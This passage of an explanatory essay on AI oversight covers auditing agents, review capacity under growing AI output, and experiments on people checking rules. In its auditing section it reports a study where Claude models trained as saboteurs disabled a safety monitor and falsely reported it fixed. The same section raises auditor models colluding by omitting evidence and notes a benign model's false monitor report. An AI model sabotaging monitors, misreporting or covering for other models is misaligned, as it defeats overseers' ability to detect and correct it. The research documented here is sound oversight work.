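| Qwen: shifting activity at one layer towards that of detected cases | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: adding a similar shift found with the probe, moderate strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: the same shift, ten times as strong | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing concepts at random, and most of the other interventions had no net effect. Only the strongest shift clearly helped, raising Qwen's detections from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards. Basu and colleagues appear to have calculated that shift from the same hazardous cases they tested it on, so it may do worse on new patients. These counts also leave out the benign cases, where the shift could cause more false alarms.

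The result for features is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers trained their autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of its features were active on each token, about six times as many as in the transcoder for Haiku. Raising 20 features out of so many may have been too small a change, and a well-trained set of features might do better. Also, neither model is large by current standards.

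A hospital could also use a probe without trying to change the model, by running the two side by side and sending any case the probe flags to a nurse. That would improve error detection, though the model would keep making the same mistakes. The hospital would need doctors to label cases to train the probe, and the nurse would not learn why the probe flagged a case.

### AI agents as auditors

Looking inside models takes expert time above all, so researchers have begun to hand the work to AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that audits take a lot of researchers' time and that there are more and more models to audit. Human auditing games are also hard to learn from, because people who know the answer can't play again and recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is nearly impossible. An agent can start afresh hundreds of times, so researchers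 can add or remove a tool and measure the difference.

Anthropic gave an investigator agent the game that three of the four human teams had won. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools, and it won 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fix on an early theory, but when Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were key to winning, so these results are more encouraging for internal tools than AuditBench's. However, Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so its success rates may be inflated.

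Two other agents did narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher named, and in 88% of runs the tests correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once and producing many possibly worrying transcripts, which a person then had to read.

The reader of those transcripts has to decide how far to trust the agent. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide the sabotage, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. One saboteur, assigned to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, made the monitor's detection functions return empty results and then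 reported that the service was fixed.

An auditing agent questioned all five models, generating about 2,100 transcripts, and wrote a report on each. Only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the reports or average scores. Sam Bowman, a co-author who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then examined the results without knowing which models were which. He classified all five correctly within two hours. He estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and a less than 50% chance for each benign model.

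The agent had found the evidence against the other two saboteurs but left it out of its summary. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But all five models, including the benign ones, behaved erratically more often than Anthropic's released models, so the clear cases were hard to pick out among thousands of mildly worrying ones. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and the measure of "bizarre" behaviour was particularly useful.

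Bowman could not have read all 2,100 transcripts, which would take 35 hours at one minute each. He ignored the agent's conclusions but relied on its ranking, and this worked because the transcripts sometimes included explicit statements of intent to sabotage. If a model hid its sabotage, the worst transcripts might receive ordinary scores and never reach a human reviewer.

A reviewer can partly check the ranking by also reading a random sample of the transcripts that the agent scored as harmless. If she reads 60 and finds nothing, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the low-scored transcripts contain sabotage she would recognise. Out of 2,000 such transcripts, nearly 100 could still contain it.

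The agent may also be unreliable in ways that a sample of its transcripts doesn't reveal. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, so a model that wanted to protect its successor could leave things out of the record. Treutlein and colleagues did not find this behavior, but one of their benign models gave a clearly false report when an audit scenario gave it the role of monitor. Using an auditor from another developer would reduce the risk of collusion, and reviewers could plant known faults in some of the models under review and count how many the agent reports. The reviewer would still have to read a good part of the underlying evidence, and each additional agent produces more to read.

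## The case that review cannot keep up with the volume

All the approaches so far need people to read something, whether a rule list, a statute, an audit report, a circuit that takes hours to trace, or the transcripts of an AI auditor. Some people think these approaches will fail for this reason. Once material arrives faster than reviewers can examine it, even skilled reviewers go on approving items because their job requires it, but look too briefly to find the mistakes.

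The argument is that a fixed number of reviewers have less time for each item as the volume grows. An item could be a refused loan, a rule that a language model has proposed, or a change to the program that calculates benefits. Five reviewers who each read for six hours a day have 1,800 minutes in total, which allows ten minutes per item if 180 items arrive each day, but only one minute if 1,800 arrive. Ten minutes may be enough to compare a small benefits change with the statute, but one minute is too short.

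### Why hiring more reviewers only buys time

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for proper review as

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the time each item needs, and C is the time reviewers have. The example team can review at most 180 items in a period. If 1,800 arrive, they need 18,000 minutes of review, so the team must leave nine in ten unread or give each item a tenth of the time it needs.

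A manager may not notice that review gets worse as volume grows. Suppose, using invented rates, that 2% of items contain a mistake, and that reviewers catch 80% of mistakes when they have ten minutes per item and 20% when they have one. With 180 items a day and ten minutes for each, they catch about three mistakes and miss fewer than one. With 1,800 items a day and one minute for each, they catch about seven and miss about 29. The number of mistakes they report has more than doubled, so review appears to be working better.

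Hiring reviewers at a steady rate delays the point at which review falls behind, but cannot prevent it if the volume keeps compounding. Suppose a team of five reviewers starts with 90 items a day, half of what it can handle, and the number grows by 30% a year. The team reaches its limit after about 2.6 years. Doubling the team at the start adds another 2.6 years. Adding one reviewer every year instead moves the limit to about five and a half years. Halving the growth rate to 15% gives the original five reviewers about five years without any hiring.

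A tool that doubles reading speed has the same effect as doubling the team. But Naito shows that load never overtakes capacity if capacity compounds at least as fast. So the argument depends on whether tools for reviewing will improve as quickly as tools for producing, which the algebra can't determine. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions.

Naito applies the argument only to settings where mistakes do serious harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a person or organisation is accountable, and anyone can submit material. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals qualify. A hospital whose own staff use AI for diagnosis doesn't, because the number of patients limits the number of diagnoses. Many decision systems resemble the hospital. For example, a lender can't refuse more loans than people apply for. But the number of rules and programs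 behind those decisions has no such limit once language models write them.

Submissions have grown quickly in some of these fields. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Reviewers had passed these papers, although anyone can check a reference in a few minutes.

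Those figures don't prove that lack of time caused the lapses, but older research on patent examiners provides more direct evidence. When a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application, she searches less and grants more patents, and the patents she grants are less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners are presumably getting better at the job, so the lost time is the more likely cause.

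### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed measurements come from software. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their number of merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, and by the end of that period it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

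Most of this code probably has nothing to do with loans or benefits. But the reviewer's job is similar, because she has to work out what a set of instructions will do and spot the ones that are wrong.

| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers who review (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
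| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Each reviewer's load probably more than doubled, since the typical pull request also grew by about three-quarters.

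Combining the rows shows that about 11 of every 100 pull requests before the target had no human review. Of the 310 that replaced them, about 99 had none, roughly nine times as many. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, but mainly because the company had more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the records don't show which ones did.

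After the target, pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to a decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

Across the whole company, the time to finish 90% of pull requests peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by having work bypass human review, not by reviewing faster.

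The company's quality figures didn't get worse, which counts against the view that it gave up too much. Reviewers merged about as large a share of pull requests as before, and the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. If thinner review had let through many serious defects, some of these figures should have changed, so the study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

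The high share of pull requests merged and the falling share of reverts are weaker evidence that reviewers were catching as many errors as before. The share merged depends on how strict the reviewers are, so it would also stay high if they approved everything. Reverts happen only after someone notices a problem. The number per developer rose 1.4 times, and their share fell because other work grew faster. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times while pull requests in general rose 1.8 times, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. The figures also don't cover outages, undiscovered defects, or how hard the code will be to maintain.

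Undiscovered errors matter more for decision rules than for most software. Customers soon complain about a broken website, whereas a change to a benefits program that wrongly refuses one claimant in 500 could go unnoticed and never be reverted.

This was also a single company, and a favourable place to try AI tools. For deployed AI systems in general, most of the evidence comes from practitioners' reports. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It lists "scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts" as a barrier, along with the cost of that monitoring and the difficulty of hiring qualified experts. Reviewers also often lack a correct answer to compare an output with, because the true outcome arrives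 late or never. NIST collected opinions and did not measure how far monitoring falls behind.

### 722 manuscripts and few qualified readers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average selected result took the equivalent of about three hours of intensive computing. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually need months or years to review a major result.

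Checking began quickly but has been piecemeal. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. For about 42% of the main results, OpenAI supplied versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings. Otherwise, specialists have been reading papers in their own fields, and apparently no one has published a count of how many they have checked.

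Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He expects most of the mathematical results OpenAI published to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results that have no Lean version, which are the majority.

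The 722 manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, and at a week per group, one person would need more than seven years. But no one person could review them all, because each narrow subject in research mathematics has its own small pool of readers. Unlike the five reviewers in the earlier example, who could swap items freely, a number theorist can't take over a paper on operator algebras.

Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Bad writing increases the time each item needs, which is L in Naito's inequality, and authors can reduce that time without hiring anyone.

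Mathematicians can leave a doubtful proof alone for years without much harm, but an agency that starts using a rule no one has read will apply it to the next claimant.

### Rationing the reviewers' time

He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output. People who share this concern propose four measures that an organisation could combine.

One is to cap what enters review. Naito's version, intended for institutions such as patent offices, works as follows:

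1. The institution estimates how much reviewing its staff can do properly in a given period.
2. It scores each submission for expected workload, using only features that a clerk or a program can count, such as pages, claims and cited references.
3. It admits submissions until their scores add up to the cap.
4. Submitters who want to go beyond the cap have to wait, and the waiting time attaches to the person's identity.

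Suppose a patent application's score is five minutes per claim, one per page and two per reference (these weights are invented). An application with three claims and ten pages scores 25 minutes. One with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references scores 530, so it uses as much of the cap as about 21 of the smaller ones. The score leaves out quality on purpose, because people judging quality when applications arrive would use up the time the cap is meant to protect, and an AI judge would make mistakes of its own.

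A cap delays good submissions along with bad ones, and rich applicants can pay to get around the obstacles. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed values, a cap keeps load within capacity for a median of three years longer than improving supervision alone. In most of the simulations, that advantage disappears if the cap's effect on load wears off within about six years.

An organisation that writes its own rules can apply a cap more simply, by producing less. The software company had 1.5 times as many reviewers as before, so if it had kept the number of pull requests per reviewer constant, it could have increased output by half instead of tripling it.

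A second measure limits how many items each reviewer handles in a day. At ten minutes an item, a reviewer with six hours can take 36 items, and the 37th waits until the next day. The limit doesn't add capacity, but managers can see a growing queue more easily than they can see reviewers speeding up. It also makes people wait longer, and a family waiting for a benefit may prefer a hasty decision today to a careful one next month. Nor can a limit make an inattentive reviewer use her ten minutes well.

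Sorting decisions by risk puts the available review time where mistakes would do the most harm. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* recommends first separating the decisions the machine may make alone from those it may only recommend and those left to people. Events such as a new version of the model, a run of complaints, or staff overruling the machine more often would then trigger closer review.

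Suppose the five reviewers receive 1,800 items a day and classify 90 as high-risk. Spending fifteen minutes on each of those takes 1,350 minutes, which leaves 450 for ten-minute checks on 45 of the others, chosen at random. After 20 working days they have checked 900 low-risk items. If none was wrong, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among low-risk items is below about 0.33%, but that could still mean five or six wrong decisions a day.

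The sorting is the weak point because a program has to do it. Reviewers would use up the whole day if they spent even a minute judging each item's risk. Any dangerous item that the program misclassifies goes into the pile that hardly anyone reads, although the random checks offer some protection. A new type of case is particularly likely to end up in the wrong pile, because whoever wrote the sorting rules had never seen one.

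The last measure, seeded errors, tests the reviewers themselves. A manager plants 20 known mistakes among the day's items without telling the team which they are. If the reviewers find 15, they have caught 75%. If they also find 30 real mistakes, there were probably about 40, so about ten got through. The manager can repeat the test at different review speeds to find out how many mistakes a one-minute review misses, which the software company's figures couldn't show.

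This estimate assumes that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. It may overstate how many real mistakes the reviewers catch, because a missing digit is easier to plant than a rule that misreads a statute. Reading 20 extra items would also take 200 of the team's 1,800 minutes, and someone has to remove the planted mistakes before they affect a real applicant.

### Checking more without reading more

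Sampling is a strong reply when one system makes many decisions. Suppose an insurer's AI tools raise its output from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week while its reviewers still check 100. The share they check falls from 10% to 2%, but they can estimate the error rate from a random sample of 100 almost as precisely as before. However, sampling can't catch most of the individual errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the reviewers will find about one error a week in either case, while the number they miss rises from about nine to 49.

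One discovery may be enough if the 49 have a common cause, since correcting a faulty rule corrects every case it covers. Defenders of review therefore worry less about the volume of decisions than about the volume of new rules. Checking 100 proofs by the same model may show how often it makes mistakes, but not whether the 101st proof is correct. Likewise, checking some of 1,800 separate changes to a program doesn't establish whether the others are correct.

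For separate items, defenders of review propose using machines to check each one. Lean does this for proofs, and similar methods can work for decision programs. A programmer might write a formal requirement that the program never refuses people for having too much income when their income is below the limit, then have software prove that the program always meets it. The reviewer then reads a one-line requirement instead of a thousand lines of code, but she still has to judge whether the requirement matches the law.

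That last step can go wrong even in mathematics. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, along with a version in Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's. Readers who trusted the paper because the code had passed would therefore have relied on an argument the computer never checked.

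Automated tests take less work to write than formal proofs. An agency can keep a file of past claims with known correct answers and test its rules against the file after every change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that software suits AI agents because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. Rules for benefits need both kinds of checking. A program can check the sums, but a lawyer has to decide whether two people count as living together. And if the same language model writes both the rule and its tests, it may misread the statute the same way in both.

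That leaves AI reviewers, which already covered 84% of pull requests at the software company. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects that AI systems will eventually both write and review academic papers, since one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. Naito objects that someone must verify the AI reviewer, and that a person who approves items because an unverified reviewer passed them is certifying work that nobody has reviewed.

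Tests of AI reviewers support a more limited role. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, so the AI reviewers found things that people had missed. But a panel of three AI reviewers matched only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans, so each extra AI reviewer adds less than an extra person would. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey after a trial at a large AI conference, in which 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points that a human would probably have caught.

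Organisations can partly answer Naito's objection with seeded errors, as they could for auditing agents. They could plant thousands, because an AI reviewer can check that many, and compare its catch rate with that of people who have ten minutes. But people still have to devise and write the errors, and their time is limited.

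## How many rules people can follow, and whether they find the mistakes

People can back up AI reviewers, or serve as the standard for judging them, only if they find mistakes themselves. Many experiments have tested whether people can follow a set of rules, but far fewer have tested whether people notice mistakes in the rules. Most participants in both kinds of experiment were not experts.

### How researchers measure comprehension

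Experimenters usually ask three kinds of question. The four-line loan list can illustrate them, with an applicant who owes 50% of her limit and has a clean record, but whose accounts average only three years old.

- Simulation: what will the list decide about her? (It will refuse her.)
- Verification: someone claims that the list approves her. Is that correct? (No.)
- Counterfactual: suppose her accounts averaged five years instead. Would the decision change? (Yes, because line 3 would approve her.)

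The experimenters count the correct answers and often record how long each one took.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) uses a definition of comprehensibility based on earlier work by Muggleton and colleagues. One model is more comprehensible than another for a given task if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random from that task. For example, if a loan officer applies two rule lists to 100 random applications and makes four mistakes with the first and eleven with the second, the first list is more comprehensible to her. Someone else might find the second list easier.

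The definition covers only whether people can apply a model, so a comprehensible model can still be nonsense. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which anybody can apply perfectly. They use "justifiability" for how well a model agrees with what its reader already knows. In these terms, the asthma rule was comprehensible but not justifiable.

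A rule can also convince people for bad reasons. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgements of learned rules from 390 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The workers showed no strong preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they leaned towards longer ones. One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a more general one that covers it. For example, "she missed a payment, rents her home and recently changed jobs" can never be true of more people than "she missed a payment", but the details make it seem more plausible. A reviewer who relies on her impression of a rule may therefore be too lenient with a long one.

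### Working through small models by hand

For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online to work out the outputs of three models by hand. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network in random order. The models each took two to five numbers, labelled "a", "b" and so on, and gave a yes-or-no output. Participants followed the tree's branches on a diagram, and used a worksheet to do every multiplication and addition for the other two models.

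After working out a model's answer, participants had to say what it would answer if one of the numbers changed slightly, this time without a blank worksheet. The researchers chose the cases so that guessing would be right half the time on each question. They analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

| Model | Right about the first answer | Right after the small change | Right both times |
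|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Tiny neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If everyone who couldn't work out the first answer guessed, only about 54% of people worked it out for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the network. After the small change, the results for the network were statistically no different from guessing.

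Slack and colleagues measured a model's size by counting the operations a computer performs to run it on one input. A tree needs about three per branch, so their example tree takes 17 operations for an input that passes five branches and 32 for one that passes ten. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Their accuracy clearly fell on trees, but showed no such trend on the other two kinds of model, perhaps because the sizes of those models varied less.

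An expert would let a computer do the arithmetic, so the low scores for the network matter mainly to outsiders. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check that a risk-assessment program scored her client correctly. The results for trees better show how hard rules are to read, because following a tree requires only comparing numbers. Even so, 23% of people got the first answer wrong. They were members of the public with at least a high school education, and the trees used letters instead of real facts, so they couldn't use the meaning of the rules to notice mistakes. A specialist who knew what the numbers meant would probably do better.

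### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the rules themselves. Their participants read if-then rules about which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They answered simulation, verification and counterfactual questions while the researchers varied three things:

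- length, from two to ten rules, with two or five items in each outcome
- new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur, of which there were one, three or five
- repetition, with the same condition appearing two to five times

New concepts slowed people most. Each one added about six seconds to the average time for a correct answer, so a rule set with five took over 20 seconds longer than a set with one. An extra rule added about one second. An extra repetition added one or two seconds, but the researchers couldn't distinguish that effect from chance. Counterfactual questions generally took longest, and people got them wrong more often than simulation questions.

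Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept was named and defined on its own line than when the rules spelled it out each time. Statutes that open with a list of definitions use the slower format. But this result may not apply to specialists, because a tax lawyer already knows most of the defined terms, while Lage's participants had to look up each one.

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to prioritise accuracy over speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing more mistakes. The participants they analysed were also unusually careful, since the researchers kept only 367 of the 900 crowd workers they recruited, mainly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. I expect a reviewer with only a minute for each item to make more mistakes on complex rules,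 because she can't take longer over them.

Some of the difficulty comes only from layout. Printed rules usually list their conditions in different orders, so a reader has to search every line for "age" or "blood pressure". In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) tested a table that gives each feature its own column. Crowd workers answered much faster with the table and were no less accurate. Replacing the numbers with small graphics gave a smaller improvement. Yuan and colleagues remark that more than about ten rules can be daunting to interpret, but their experiment did not test this.

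### Why a set is harder to review than its rules

If each extra rule adds only a second, someone could search all 301 rules of the lymphedema model in five or six minutes to find those that apply to one patient. That is a rough guess, since Lage and colleagues tested no set longer than ten rules. But finding the rules for one patient is much easier than checking whether the whole set works.

A reviewer who checks rules one at a time can miss the harm they cause together. For example, a benefits office might stop payments to anyone who hasn't answered a letter within 14 days, and send all letters to claimants' home addresses. Each rule looks reasonable, but together they could cut off a claimant who spends three weeks in hospital.

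To catch such problems, she has to consider the rules in combination, and n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The table assumes one minute per rule and one minute per pair.

| Rules | Time to read each rule once | Pairs | Time to check each pair once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 minutes | 6 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 45 | 45 minutes |
| 50 | 50 minutes | 1,225 | about 20 hours |
| 301 | about 5 hours | 45,150 | about 750 hours |
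| 12,802 | about 213 hours | 81,939,201 | about 1.4 million hours |

For the lymphedema model, 750 hours is about 19 working weeks. The reviewer can skip many pairs because the two rules never apply to the same person, such as a rule for patients under 40 and a rule for patients over 60. Software can find these pairs for her, but if it eliminated nine in ten pairs, she would still have about 75 hours of work. Problems can also involve three rules at once, and 301 rules make about 4.5 million groups of three.

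Checking one decision takes far less time, since the seven rules that apply to a patient make only 21 pairs. Additive models also avoid most of the problem because they keep their effects separate, so a reviewer of the pneumonia model has only 56 graphs to examine. This may be a better reason than higher accuracy to prefer additive models to long rule sets.

A rule can also be correct for the cases its developers had in mind but fail when a system applies it to others. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns corrections of its answers into small, reusable programs. The researchers simulated the corrections by supplying the right values for 299 questions, and the system wrote and validated 24 programs. On 1,201 new questions, its F1 score, which takes account of both missing and wrong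 values, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on 17 questions about one class of drugs, the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring group of questions, and its score fell from 100% to 5.9%.

An expert who read that rule alongside the questions it came from might well have approved it. To catch the mistake, she would also have had to ask where else the system might apply it.

### Seeing the formula and missing its mistake

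The best-known experiments on error detection used a much simpler model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 crowd workers estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Another used eight facts about each apartment, but the researchers built it to make the same predictions for the apartments they compared.

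The researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups saw either the two-fact or the eight-fact model, with its formula either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. After ten practice apartments, the four groups with a model guessed what it would predict for a new apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The dollar figures below come from the 2021 published version and cover ten ordinary apartments.

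| What people saw | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average gap between their own estimate and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Two facts, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight facts, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Eight facts, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

Seeing the two-fact formula reduced people's error in predicting the model's estimates by more than a third, but seeing the eight-fact formula didn't help. People did not follow the model more closely when they understood it better, though they would have been more accurate if they had. People who had a model were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average in their own estimates, compared with $331,000 for the group without one, but the model was more accurate than any group.

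The researchers then showed them apartments whose prices the model got badly wrong. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds $1.05 million for the bathrooms, so it greatly overvalues the apartment. The groups that could see the formula estimated a little over $1.4 million on average, compared with about $1.3 million for the groups that couldn't. People who saw why the model's prediction was so high corrected it less. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, and got the same result.

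Another experiment with 1,000 people didn't show this effect. These participants estimated the price of every apartment before they saw the model, so they had perhaps already noticed the odd apartments. When they gave a final answer, they saw their own first estimate rather than their guess at the model's estimate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the visible formula overloaded people with numbers, so people paid less attention to the apartment. They tested this on 800 new participants, all using the two-fact model. This time participants didn't guess the model's prediction first, so those guesses couldn't influence their final estimates. Half saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives the average estimates, and lower figures mean that people corrected more of the model's mistake.

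| Apartment | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, with warning | Hidden, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people who saw the formula gave estimates $110,000 higher for each apartment than people who did not see it, a difference of 8% for the larger apartment and 12% for the smaller. With a warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the smaller one.

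This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, because a warning would help anyone who had missed the extra bathrooms, whatever the reason. Misplaced trust is another possible explanation. In the experiment with New York prices, people who saw the two-fact formula were slightly more confident in the model than those who saw neither the formula nor a short model, but this difference did not appear at the lower prices.

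The experiment also measured the detection of mistakes narrowly. The researchers invented the apartments in the last table, so these have no true price, and they treated a lower estimate as a sign that a participant had noticed the problem. They never asked participants whether the formula was wrong, and those who lowered their estimates may not have known why the model's figure was too high.

The researchers found the mistake by reading the formula. They noticed that it gave far too much weight to bathrooms and designed apartments to exploit this, and they write that a black box would have made this analysis harder. They had time, statistical training and a reason to look for faults, while the crowd workers were paid a flat fee to estimate prices. So a visible formula can help someone reviewing a model before it is used but distract an official using it to decide individual cases. An agency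 could give the official the result and a warning about unusual cases, and show the formula only on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest something similar but did not test it.

Experts may be prone to these effects too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only laypeople and say that data scientists or specialists might behave differently. But the 2021 version of their paper cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted two common interpretability tools too much and misused them. One of these tools builds additive models. Lage and colleagues cite research on clinical decision software in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance.

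People can also use an explanation without learning much from it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers studied a simple model that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake by giving each word a weight. Some of them could see the weights during practice. On new reviews without the weights, they guessed the model's label correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had never seen them. While the weights were visible, people could edit a review so that its label changed in 36.7% of cases, compared with 8.2% for people who couldn't see them. Once the weights were gone, the two groups' figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. This suggests that reviewers should be able to see the model's workings while they look for its mistakes, rather than rely on having studied them earlier.

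### What inspectors find in spreadsheets

Spreadsheets offer better evidence on people whose job is to find mistakes. Each formula is a rule written by a person, and tax officials and auditors check these rules. *Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments* (2008), which describes how UK customs and tax officers chose spreadsheets to test in depth, cites two studies of error detection. In a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, individual inspectors found only around 50% of errors, and in a 1996 study by Panko, teams of two or more found around 80%. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) also gives a figure of 80% for groups that check a spreadsheet cell by cell, and says this is the only approach that researchers had shown to reduce errors.

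These rates come from different studies, so the difference between them may not be due to teamwork alone. At these rates, if a benefits program contained 40 errors, one inspector would miss about 20 and a team about eight. The team's advantage is about what we would expect if inspectors found errors independently. If each found half the errors, two would find 75% between them and three would find 87.5%. Inspectors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

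The figures for seeded errors need particular caution. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), earlier studies did not seed errors carefully, which can make inspectors and software look better than they are. In that paper's test on 44 spreadsheets made by participants in earlier research, the error-flagging features of two inspection programs did very poorly compared with people.

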